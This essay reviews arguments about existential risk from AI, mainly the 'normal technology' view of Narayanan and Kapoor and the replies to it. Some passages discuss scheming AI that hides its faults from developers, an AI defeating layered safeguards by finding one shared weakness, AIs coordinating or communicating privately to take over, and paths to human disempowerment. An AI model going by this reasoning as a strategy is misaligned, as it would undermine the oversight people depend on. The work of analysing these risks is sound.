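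Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people will get only one try, because methods developed on weak AI must work the first time on AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between the two. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range where people can notice problems and fix them. OpenAI made its models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 far more controllable in this way. This is Garfinkel's argument from gradual progress again. But an AI that schemed successfully would not show developers the faults they need to fix.

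But evidence other than behaviour could refute the theory. If researchers learned to read a network's goals from its numbers, they could check whether a well-behaved AI was pretending. Soares called access to those numbers a reason for hope, but thought research on how to read them was moving too slowly.

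## The argument as a chain from capability to power: the normal technology view

The arguments from evolution and counting are about what an AI would want. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from how an AI would get enough power for its wants to matter. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that people and institutions largely decide how much power AI systems have and usually hand it over slowly. That September they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter of the same name.

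Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of life but remained tools. When they call AI normal technology, they are describing today's AI, predicting how it will develop in the foreseeable future, and recommending how to treat it. They don't claim that AI will stop improving. They describe what they consider the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and say they don't know what comes after it. They point out that someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted computers.

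### The chain and where they cut it

Narayanan and Kapoor restate the case they oppose, which they call the superintelligence view, as a causal chain:

1. AI systems become more and more capable.
2. Their capability brings them more and more power.
3. Their power leads to a loss of human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and think it irrelevant whether the result is humanlike or superhuman. People could still break the chain by stopping capable systems from becoming powerful, or by stopping powerful systems from acting against human interests. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, those who fear superintelligence have little hope of keeping very capable systems away from power, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be the main defence, and want to limit the power that capable systems get.

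Narayanan and Kapoor summarize their thesis in the guide. They argue that a long causal chain lies between an increase in AI capability and its effects on society. Benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to shape the results and need to worry less about how fast capabilities grow. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find all this "almost tautological".

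The chain has the merit of treating AI gaining power and people losing control as separate events, a distinction that Bales complained most discussions fail to make. But it leaves out the AI's goals. Bostrom, Carlsmith and MIRI all say that a capable AI would gain power because it would seek it. The chain gives no reason why capability leads to power, so a reader can easily assume that AI systems get power only when people give it to them. A bank might give an AI power by letting it approve loans, but an AI might also take power by stealing a password, and slow and careful adoption protects people only in the first case.

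The description of the other side also doesn't fit MIRI, which is pessimistic about both ways of breaking the chain. That is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent anyone from building superhuman AI.

### Power instead of intelligence

Warnings about superintelligence often include a drawing that places animals, people and future machines along a single line of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on one scale. More importantly, they think the right thing to measure is power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

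Grace made a similar point with her example of a genius in the Stone Age. Narayanan and Kapoor go further by counting AI among the tools. They would therefore compare an AI with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent.

Chess looks like a counterexample, since a grandmaster can hardly improve on a chess program's suggestions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines win at chess because it rewards fast calculation, and that few real-world tasks do. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people stay in charge of the whole.

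As in chess, a person with an AI can do at least as well as the AI alone by copying its answers, but only if the AI gives its best answers. A general whose AI adviser secretly works against him is weaker for having it. The claim that people with AI will match any AI therefore assumes that their own AI systems are trustworthy, which proponents of the existential risk argument doubt.

The AI Futures Project attacked a different part of the argument. This group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) answers the complaint about scales with a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and several others, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which purports to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. The paper argues that size has no single scale, since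 nobody can say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. It adds that if size means weight, a hot-air balloon seems to have a negative size, and that a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than either the person or the train. Despite these puzzles, a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person.

The AI Futures Project thinks intelligence works the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

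The parody is a successful reply to the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but a much weaker reply to the claim about power, because a jumbo jet is far larger than its pilot and still goes where the pilot steers it. The AI Futures Project itself doubted that the dispute over the word "superintelligence" mattered much, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that dangerously capable systems are worth discussing.

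### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view of human ability testable. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that much of the error in both areas comes from chance and cannot be eliminated, and that people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

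Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single event is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given all the available evidence, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. Over many such elections, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. This is the irreducible error, because no forecaster with the same evidence can average a lower score, however intelligent. A forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22. If human teams are already that close to the minimum, a machine can improve on their scores very little.

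But the limit depends on the evidence. Suppose a closer look would show that half of these candidates had a 90% chance and the other half 50%. A forecaster who could tell them apart would average (0.09 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.17. So an AI might still beat people by noticing things they miss.

The AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit to forecasting accuracy but sees no reason why it should lie at the human level. The best forecaster in a village loses to the best in a city, who loses to the best in the world. Forecasting methods have also improved. Philip Tetlock began measuring the accuracy of political forecasts in the 1980s and later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015 the website Metaculus developed ways to combine many people's forecasts into better ones. Someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional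 pundits. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the limit might be exactly where people are now, and says only that Narayanan and Kapoor have given little evidence that it is.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never took the limit to be a fixed number, since better polling and training improve forecasts. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of calculation, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the data. They add that better AI may improve both sides of the comparison. This last point could make the prediction trivial, because a human team allowed to use the strongest AI available can copy its forecast and never fall far behind. The prediction is meaningful only if the team's tools stay simple, as the original wording requires.

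Narayanan and Kapoor stress self-interest in their discussion of persuasion because existing tests mostly leave it out. In one study, researchers asked some people only whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and asked others to donate a £20 bonus to charity. The first group had nothing to lose by changing their minds, and people often give to charity unprompted, so neither result is much evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The AI Futures Project answers that nobody who had met only the people of one village could have predicted someone as persuasive as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

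Even if both predictions come true, they rule out only some ways of gaining power. The AI Futures Project argues that machines no more capable than the brightest humans would still be an enormous challenge if they ran many times faster and people could copy them at will. Karnofsky's version of the argument relies on the same point and does not require any machine to forecast better than a good human team.

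### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to gain power slowly because a new capability has to pass through several stages, as electricity did, before it changes anything.

| Stage | What happens | With electricity | What slows it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods | Working out electromagnetism | Cost of computing, and crowding around popular ideas |
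| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | Building electrical appliances | Products have to learn from real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Buying a generator for a factory | People have to change habits and learn the risks |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, laws and customs change | Redesigning factories around production lines | Organisations and institutions change slowly |

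At first, factory owners simply replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The big improvement came only when they rearranged the whole factory, retrained the workers and changed how they managed them, which took about 40 years.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Epic, a company that makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help find undiagnosed patients. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such faults are hard to find in complex models, and that this is a major reason why institutions making important decisions about people still mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Self-driving cars improved through repeated practice and feedback,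 much as the program AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars took more than twenty years, because it is not safe to let a car learn by crashing.

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious adopters of AI, while the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Many doctors now type their cases into ChatGPT without their hospital's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from relying on it, and that a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

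Both can be right, because they are predicting different things. The effect of AI on wages or productivity depends heavily on how quickly most firms adopt it, while a catastrophe might need only a few reckless users. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious gap.

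AI companies fit the four stages least well. They are skilled at using AI, few regulations restrict them, and they can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have it. A company that does this skips most of the steps in the table, because it doesn't have to sell a product, persuade customers or satisfy an outside body such as a hospital board. The AI Futures Project expects the resulting systems to become capable enough to remove the remaining barriers, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

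The reply also doubts that the slow progress of self-driving cars reveals a lasting limit on the speed of progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently from experience would not need twenty years. One reader, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, was not convinced by this example. He suspected that learners were reusing balance and movement skills they already had.

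The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will take over research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. It adds that steep growth can be continuous, like the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away. So the two sides disagree about speed, and their dispute does not depend on the sudden jump that Garfinkel questioned.

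### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor say that discussions of control concentrate too much on two extremes. In one, developers align the AI and trust it to make safe decisions. In the other, a person approves everything it does, which either turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a rival who skips the approval. Engineers in other fields have developed many methods that lie in between:

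- Auditors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software watches a system as it runs and calls a person when something looks wrong.
- A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it breaks down, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set limit.
- Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires.
- Designers make important actions reversible.
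- Simpler and more reliable AI systems supervise more capable ones that may be unreliable.

None of these requires the AI to have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can give the same protection, at least against people who misuse AI. An AI that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Mail filters, secure browsers and trained staff can still stop the fraud, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defences to work against misaligned AI too.

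They think companies will mostly adopt such controls out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most careful and did best, while Uber sold its unit and Cruise lost its licence. They admit that the market did not work this way in social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product. They therefore want regulation to fill the gaps.

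Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip story in the same way. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible, and it ignored the traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Garfinkel made the same point with his house-cleaning robot, and both arguments have difficulty with an AI that behaves well only until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They say developers can look inside the system, use other AI to detect lies, and rely on defences elsewhere if detection fails.

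The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are this careful. In July 2025, the social network X's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" after the company had told it to avoid political correctness. The project takes this as an example of a company failing to check how a system would behave before deploying it, with the result that the system interpreted an instruction too literally.

It also objects that control works only up to a certain level of ability. It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password stops every attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing can stop. Intelligence agencies know this, so besides relying on computer security, they try to make sure that their own staff are not enemy spies, which is a form of alignment. The AI Futures Project values control in the early period, when AI is close to human level,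 because it gives people time to find something better, but does not expect it to hold against much more capable systems.

Defence in depth works well against accidents and ordinary criminals, but less well against an adversary who studies it. Suppose an AI has to get past three safeguards, each of which stops 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But an AI that understood the safeguards could look for one fault that disabled all three, and the success rate could then be close to one in ten.

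Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no AI will be that far ahead, because people with AI will always be roughly as capable. This makes their two main claims depend on each other. People can keep up with a dangerous AI only if their own AI systems are under control, and they can keep those systems under control only if no AI gets too far ahead of them. People could avoid this circularity by starting with weak systems that they have good reason to trust and using those to supervise stronger ones, as in the last item on the list above. But the strategy then depends on how large a gap in ability such supervision can bridge, which the essay doesn't establish.

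Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, by which they mean that the risk may turn out to be zero and that research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observation settled whether it would. A 10% risk of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, and more research will not remove that uncertainty.

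The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of nuclear war also vary widely and depend on discoverable facts, such as a government's plans. It compares the attitude to that of people in early 2020 who declined to prepare for Covid because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. The comparison is fair criticism of anyone who concludes that a speculative risk deserves no preparation, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not go that far. They want governments to fund research to reduce the uncertainty and to build the capacity to withstand shocks of any kind, but they oppose restricting who may build powerful AI.

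### Accepting one half without the other

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one and reject the other without contradiction. The economic argument is that better AI will not remove the barriers to its spread. The safety argument is that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

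The journalist Derek Thompson did this. As Narayanan and Kapoor report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he agreed with them that AI would change the job market slowly, but thought its risks abnormal enough to justify preventing companies from selling some products. In reply, they concede that slow adoption by organisations does not hold attackers back, so they base their argument about misuse on the balance between attack and defence and on how well society can recover from harm.

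The concession is about human attackers, but it applies just as well to a misaligned AI that wants power, which would not wait for firms to reorganise or regulators to approve it. The slow spread of AI, the best-supported part of the normal technology view, therefore limits the power that people give to AI systems but offers little protection against systems that take it. For protection against such systems, the view depends entirely on its argument about control.

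### Whether the limits survive self-improvement

The AI Futures Project says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about recursive self-improvement. It expects AI to begin this process within two to ten years, and to become so capable as a result that every argument about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are external, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

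Narayanan developed this reply in a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The hard part of developing a cancer treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. No amount of computation in a laboratory replaces them, though people often say that a superintelligent AI would cure cancer. He also complained that "recursive self-improvement" can refer to anything from programs that try small adjustments to their own design, which have existed for years, to one that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers.

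The example is convincing about cures but less so about danger, because many of the limits on medicine exist to protect patients. Someone who wants to harm people does not have to show that a drug is safe. A hostile AI would still need materials, equipment and time for experiments, but these physical limits are looser than the ones Narayanan describes.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the opposing view into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far better than any human at almost every cognitive task, and that the world will change radically very soon after. Narayanan's external limits directly answer the third claim and partly answer the second. But a person could believe all three and expect a wonderful future, because none of them is about misaligned goals. A critic who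 refutes them has shown that the change will be slower, which gives people more time but does not make the systems safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also qualified their own position. In a footnote in the guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the lecture, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind. In September 2026, he commented on figures Anthropic had published about how much of its research AI now does. He expected people to remain a bottleneck even if AI carried out every task that anyone could specify, because they would still do the work between the tasks. He called this bottleneck essential for staying in control, and said that the balance can break with "full RSI", a closed loop with no people in it.

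So self-improvement could remove at least one limit outside the system, the researchers who supervise the redesign, although trials and laws would remain. Narayanan proposed that governments regulate the closed loop itself, which he thought a better target than the amount of computing power a company uses. His view of where the danger lies is therefore close to that of the AI Futures Project, although he does not share its view that such a loop would lead to superintelligence.

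## Premises the three claims leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor's chain leaves out the AI's goals. Grace's three claims include them, but even if superhuman AI would be goal-directed, have bad goals and be able to overpower people, humanity might still avoid catastrophe, because people might never build such systems or might catch their faults in time. Humanity could also lose its future even if no AI has bad goals.

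Adding an omitted joint premise lowers the probability of the conclusion, because that premise must also be true for the argument to work, while adding an omitted alternative path raises it, because the conclusion can then be reached in another way.

Suppose a reader gives each of Grace's claims a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If there is only an 80% chance that anyone builds such systems, the figure falls to 27%. Suppose also that in the other 73% of cases there is a 10% chance that humanity loses control in some way that involves no AI with bad goals. That adds about seven percentage points and brings the total back to about 35%.

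Pointing out an unstated joint premise lowers someone's estimate of the risk only if they had been taking that premise for granted. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* finds all three claims likely and says that a change of view on any one of them would change its overall assessment. That is the right way to treat joint premises, but the assessment should change less if other paths to the same outcome are also likely.

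### Building the systems despite the danger

Grace leaves open whether anyone will build superhuman AI, since her first claim begins "If superhuman AI systems are built". Dung addresses this question in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One of his premises is that if people can build AI capable of this, they will, because of incentives and coordination problems. For example, every company might prefer that nobody built such a system, but each might build one for fear that a rival would get there first. Carlsmith's second premise is similar. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, so they don't need such a premise.

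Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises writers on AI risk for treating technology as a force that develops by itself. He borrows a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People therefore choose both whether to invent a technology and whether to adopt it.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks superhuman AI is inevitable, but Dung's premise does not depend on that. In a coordination problem, people can all choose freely and still produce a result nobody wanted. Evidence that rival companies or countries can agree to hold back, and can check that the others are doing so, would be a much stronger objection.

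The premise is also connected to whether people would correct a dangerous system in time, because people are more likely to deploy a system, and less likely to fix it, when they cannot see its faults. A reader who assigns probabilities to both should therefore estimate the chance of correction given that people have already chosen to deploy the system. Using a general estimate of how well people fix things would make the danger look smaller than it is.

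### Failing to correct errors in time

Grace partly points out this omission. She imagines a world in which AI at first does only a tiny fraction of all the thinking, and its share grows over several decades until it does most of it. By then, people would have long experience of dealing with its attempts to gain power.

The opposing view is Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people get only one try, which Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) called the "first critical try". He did not say that the problem was insoluble, and thought people could probably solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He set out the argument most fully in a 2026 essay, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In outline:

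1. At some point there will be enough machine intelligence in the world to kill everyone if it turned against people.
2. Before then, developers can test their safety methods only where a failure would not kill everyone.
3. Those tests differ from the real case. The AI is less capable, and if it reasons well, it knows that it could not win.
4. The methods therefore have to work the first time that people's lives depend on them, because nobody will be left to learn from a failure.

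Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. Even if they repay the ten dollars, they may be waiting for an amount worth stealing.

Yudkowsky also uses examples from engineering to argue that a system for fixing errors can itself break. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could send it new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, they sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the program that aimed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more corrections.

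In 1993, NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but they had never run this probe under those exact conditions.

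In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith agrees that people cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone, but says they can learn from smaller ones, for instance by catching an AI that tries to take over. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as when they landed on the moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that no safe test of an AI will be similar enough, which someone would have to show separately.

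Paul Christiano had similarly complained that Yudkowsky often moves from saying that people must succeed on the first critical try to saying that they can learn nothing beforehand. Another researcher, Sam Marks, thought, like Garfinkel, that AI systems' first attempts at deception might be clumsy enough to learn from. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that even if people learned something, the question was whether they would learn enough.

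The disagreement is about quantities. One commenter on the essay described it as a comparison between how fast an AI goes wrong and how fast people can notice and correct it. The Viking engineers could no longer correct their lander once its antenna moved. Yudkowsky's examples show that careful engineers can fail this way, but not how often they do. Viking 1 is also an odd choice, because it had worked on another planet for six years before the mistake. The moon landing is not a close parallel either, since nothing on the moon was trying to mislead the astronauts.

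The possible harm also depends on the kind of fault. Another commenter pointed out that people may get only one try against an AI that schemes to seize power, but could survive and study one that only cheats on its tasks. Anyone who accepts a figure like Carlsmith's 25% for scheming should think that most alignment failures would leave people able to try again, unless other kinds of failure can also become lethal.

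Another question was whether an AI that tried to take over would also be doing something for the first time, and would probably fail. One answer was that both sides in a war get only one try, and the winner only has to make fewer mistakes than the loser. The same person also doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent later ones for good.

Success on the first try would not remove the risk, because people would go on building new systems. If each of 100 systems carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. But if the risk started at 1% and halved with each new system, the total would stay below 2% no matter how many systems people built. To keep the total risk low, correcting errors therefore has to make each new system much safer than the last.

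Adding this premise lowers the probability of catastrophe most for people who expect AI to improve gradually, since they have the most reason to think that warnings will come in time. Yudkowsky's argument gives them reason to worry about how useful the warnings will be, but his examples do not show that people are nearly certain to fail.

### AI systems that do not check one another

Bostrom's argument did not depend on many AI systems acting together, because in it one system would outpace the rest. Grace's third claim is about what many systems could do together, but she doesn't separately list the objection that they might hold one another back.

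Carlsmith treats this in detail in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. He separates four ways in which AI systems might become able to kill or disempower everyone:

- A single AI could do it without help from any other AI.
- A group of AIs could do it by coordinating, and would be able to coordinate.
- A group of AIs could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
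- A group of AIs could do it without coordinating, even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

He thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI is ever strong enough to take over. But they may need other AIs to do this. It might take a superintelligent AI to defend computers against a superintelligent hacker, and another to supervise an assistant whose work no human can follow. The defenders would then be powerful enough to take over if they joined forces with the AIs they were guarding against. People could reduce this danger by relying on tools that have no goals, or by denying AIs any private way to communicate.

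Cutting off communication would not prevent AIs from seeking power at about the same time. A war or natural disaster might make this easier for all of them at once. One AI's open attempt might also encourage others to join in, or to act before people tightened their controls. Attempts spread out over time would be easier to handle. If one AI escapes from a laboratory and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people may have dealt with the first before they have to deal with the second.

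Bales adds a reason for hope. If several AI systems compete for power, humans might ally with some against others. An AI that attacked people would also risk retaliation, so it might prefer to trade with them, as countries often do instead of going to war. But Bales notes that an AI could still use trade to gain power over people.

Carlsmith observes that no person today could take over the world without the cooperation of others, but that some groups might be able to if all their members worked together. He asks how much of our confidence that they won't depends on their good intentions, and how much on other obstacles. One such obstacle is that people disagree about almost everything, which makes a conspiracy hard to organise. Many AI systems, however, might be copies of a few models and therefore have the same faults.

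Adding this premise to Grace's claims lowers their joint probability, because the systems might check one another. But it replaces Bostrom's premise that a single AI will dominate, which is much more demanding than Carlsmith's list of several ways people could lose control. Someone who doubts Bostrom's premise should therefore lower their estimate of the risk by less than if it were the only version.

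### Permanent, and as bad as extinction

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent. Extinction always is, but people who survive disempowerment might regain power, so Carlsmith's fifth premise specifies that the disempowerment is permanent. Grace's second claim addresses how bad the result would be by comparing it to an empty universe, but does not say that it would last. She also thinks "control" is a vague idea.

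People can lose control and later regain it, as countries do after an occupation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. The first can hold even when people are numerous and well off.

Bales describes how a loss of control might be temporary. An AI has the most reason to dominate people when it is strong enough to do so but still needs their labour or fears their resistance, a range he calls the Goldilocks zone. A much stronger AI might have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from humans, so it might leave them alone. He admits that such an AI could still change the world in dangerous ways, and would have one less reason to avoid harming people.

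Whether it left them alone would depend largely on how far its goals extend, as in Grace's objection about short-term goals. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have goals with no limit on time or scale. If their goals are mostly limited, they are less likely to attempt a takeover, and any takeover is less likely to be permanent.

How bad a permanent loss would be depends partly on values. A comfortable but powerless existence might be almost as great a loss as extinction when compared with the best future humanity could have had, but it might be an improvement on the lives people have now. Having to assume that the loss would be very bad therefore does little to weaken an argument that predicts extinction, but it can greatly weaken one that predicts only a loss of influence.

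### Losing control without bad goals

The three claims assume that the danger comes from AI systems that want something bad. In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
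2. They do so partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may be better at earning the rewards.
5. A problem in one system can make the others worse. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend money on changing laws and public opinion.
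6. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even the ability to feed themselves.

Today, workers receive about 60% of US income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Companies need people as workers and customers, so they have a reason to make what people want. Governments similarly need citizens who pay taxes, and soldiers, who might refuse an order to shoot citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and used automated police might have even less reason to listen.

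The argument does not depend on Grace's claims that AI will be goal-directed and that its goals will be bad, because each AI could do exactly what its owner asked. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that did not, so even owners who disliked handing decisions to AI would have a reason to do it. Grace did not point out this path. Her third claim includes a gradual route to AI control, but only for systems that already have bad goals.

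*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, suggests that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If these teams are more efficient, but the people in them let the AI's output replace their own judgement, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

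Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people could use one societal system to correct another. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but this would turn the economic problem into a political one, because citizens would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that this kind of catastrophe is about ten times less likely than one from misaligned AI or from a few people using AI to seize extreme power. He thinks the convincing versions of the story depend on one of those two things. If AI systems really served their owners, he argues, people could have them invest their money, give them honest warnings and look after their interests. People could also deal with problems as they appeared, and handing decisions to such systems might even be good, since humans are often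 selfish and incompetent. If Davidson is right about the ratio, this path would add about three percentage points instead of seven in the earlier numerical example.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can own things without controlling them. Many British institutions still act in the king's name, although he has little say in what they do. People who lived on investments would also be more vulnerable than people who lived on wages, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more. The comparison with kings is weakened by the fact that British kings lost much of their power through rebellion and war, which looks more like an open struggle for control than an unnoticed drift.

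Davidson's reply is strongest if each person has an AI that serves them, and weaker if most AI systems serve companies and governments, whose interests can differ from those of everyone who works for or owns them. An AI could then be aligned, in the sense of doing what it was asked to do, and still help push people aside.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance that major change usually meets. Fear of AI could itself lead people to organise, pass laws or fight over its use, long before machines ran the economy. He is right that the scenarios underrate open conflict but wrong to suggest that they contain no opposing forces, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss several and argue that they could fail. The important question is when resistance would come, because strikes and protests work best while companies and governments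 still need people. They would therefore have to happen before most of the damage was visible.

This path avoids the dispute about AI's goals, but it shares other premises with the argument it bypasses. Both require that companies and governments adopt AI widely, that people fail to reverse the trend, and that the loss is permanent. Better international agreements on deploying AI would therefore reduce both risks. So the two probabilities are not independent, and the 10% in the example has to be an estimate for cases where the three claims, or the premise that anyone builds the systems, are false.

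AI Impacts lists another path to catastrophe that doesn't require misaligned AI. People who mostly agree about what is good in the present world might want very different things if they had far more power. AI could let some of them get what they want, and the result might be catastrophic by everyone else's values. One counterargument on the same list is that this applies to anything that gives people more power, so it does not show that AI is unusually dangerous. Another is that people's values may turn out to be similar after enough reflection.

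## Whether a different set of premises moves the weak point

Two people can agree on what an argument contains, divide it into premises differently, and then disagree about which premise is weakest. Jenner and Treutlein show how this happens in their reply to Grace, where they changed her premises before answering her objections.

### What Jenner and Treutlein changed

Jenner and Treutlein used their weaker sense of "goal-directed", which does not require anything like a utility maximiser. They also replaced Grace's "somewhat" superhuman AI with systems that people keep improving until some can disempower humanity, because they thought "somewhat" left it unclear how dangerous such an AI would be. They acknowledge that these changes affect which parts of the argument matter most.

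Under the new wording, the first claim is nearly trivial, since people build AI in order to achieve things. The third is much easier to accept, because it no longer depends on how strong any particular system is. But Grace's doubts still apply to other parts of the argument:

| Grace's doubt | Where she raises it | What it becomes in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Useful AI may be far from a maximiser | Claim 1 | Do very hard objectives lead an AI to harmful methods? |
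| Buyers will avoid harmful systems | Claim 1 | Will people notice the harm in time to change course? |
| An AI's values may be close enough to ours | Claim 2 | Are the errors small in every situation? |
| An AI slightly smarter than a person cannot defeat a society | Claim 3 | Will people keep building stronger AI, and will defences keep up? |

The second row matters most because it depends on how long developers can keep building a system, watching it fail and repairing it. This has to work at least until AI can take over alignment research or someone uses AI to make the world safe in another way. Jenner and Treutlein think it will quite likely stop working too soon, but they list this as a point on which a reasonable critic might disagree. They ask whether safety methods will fail before people can replace them, while Grace had asked whether useful AI would be a maximiser.

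The change is legitimate, and a critic can no longer refute the argument just by showing that AI will not be a utility maximiser. But it brings new commitments. Jenner and Treutlein assume that AI able to disempower humanity is technically possible, and say that many sceptics will dispute this. They also treated safety as eventually reaching a permanently secure state. A commenter objected that the total risk can stay low without such a state if the risk falls fast enough, and one of the two authors agreed that this was a weakness of their post.

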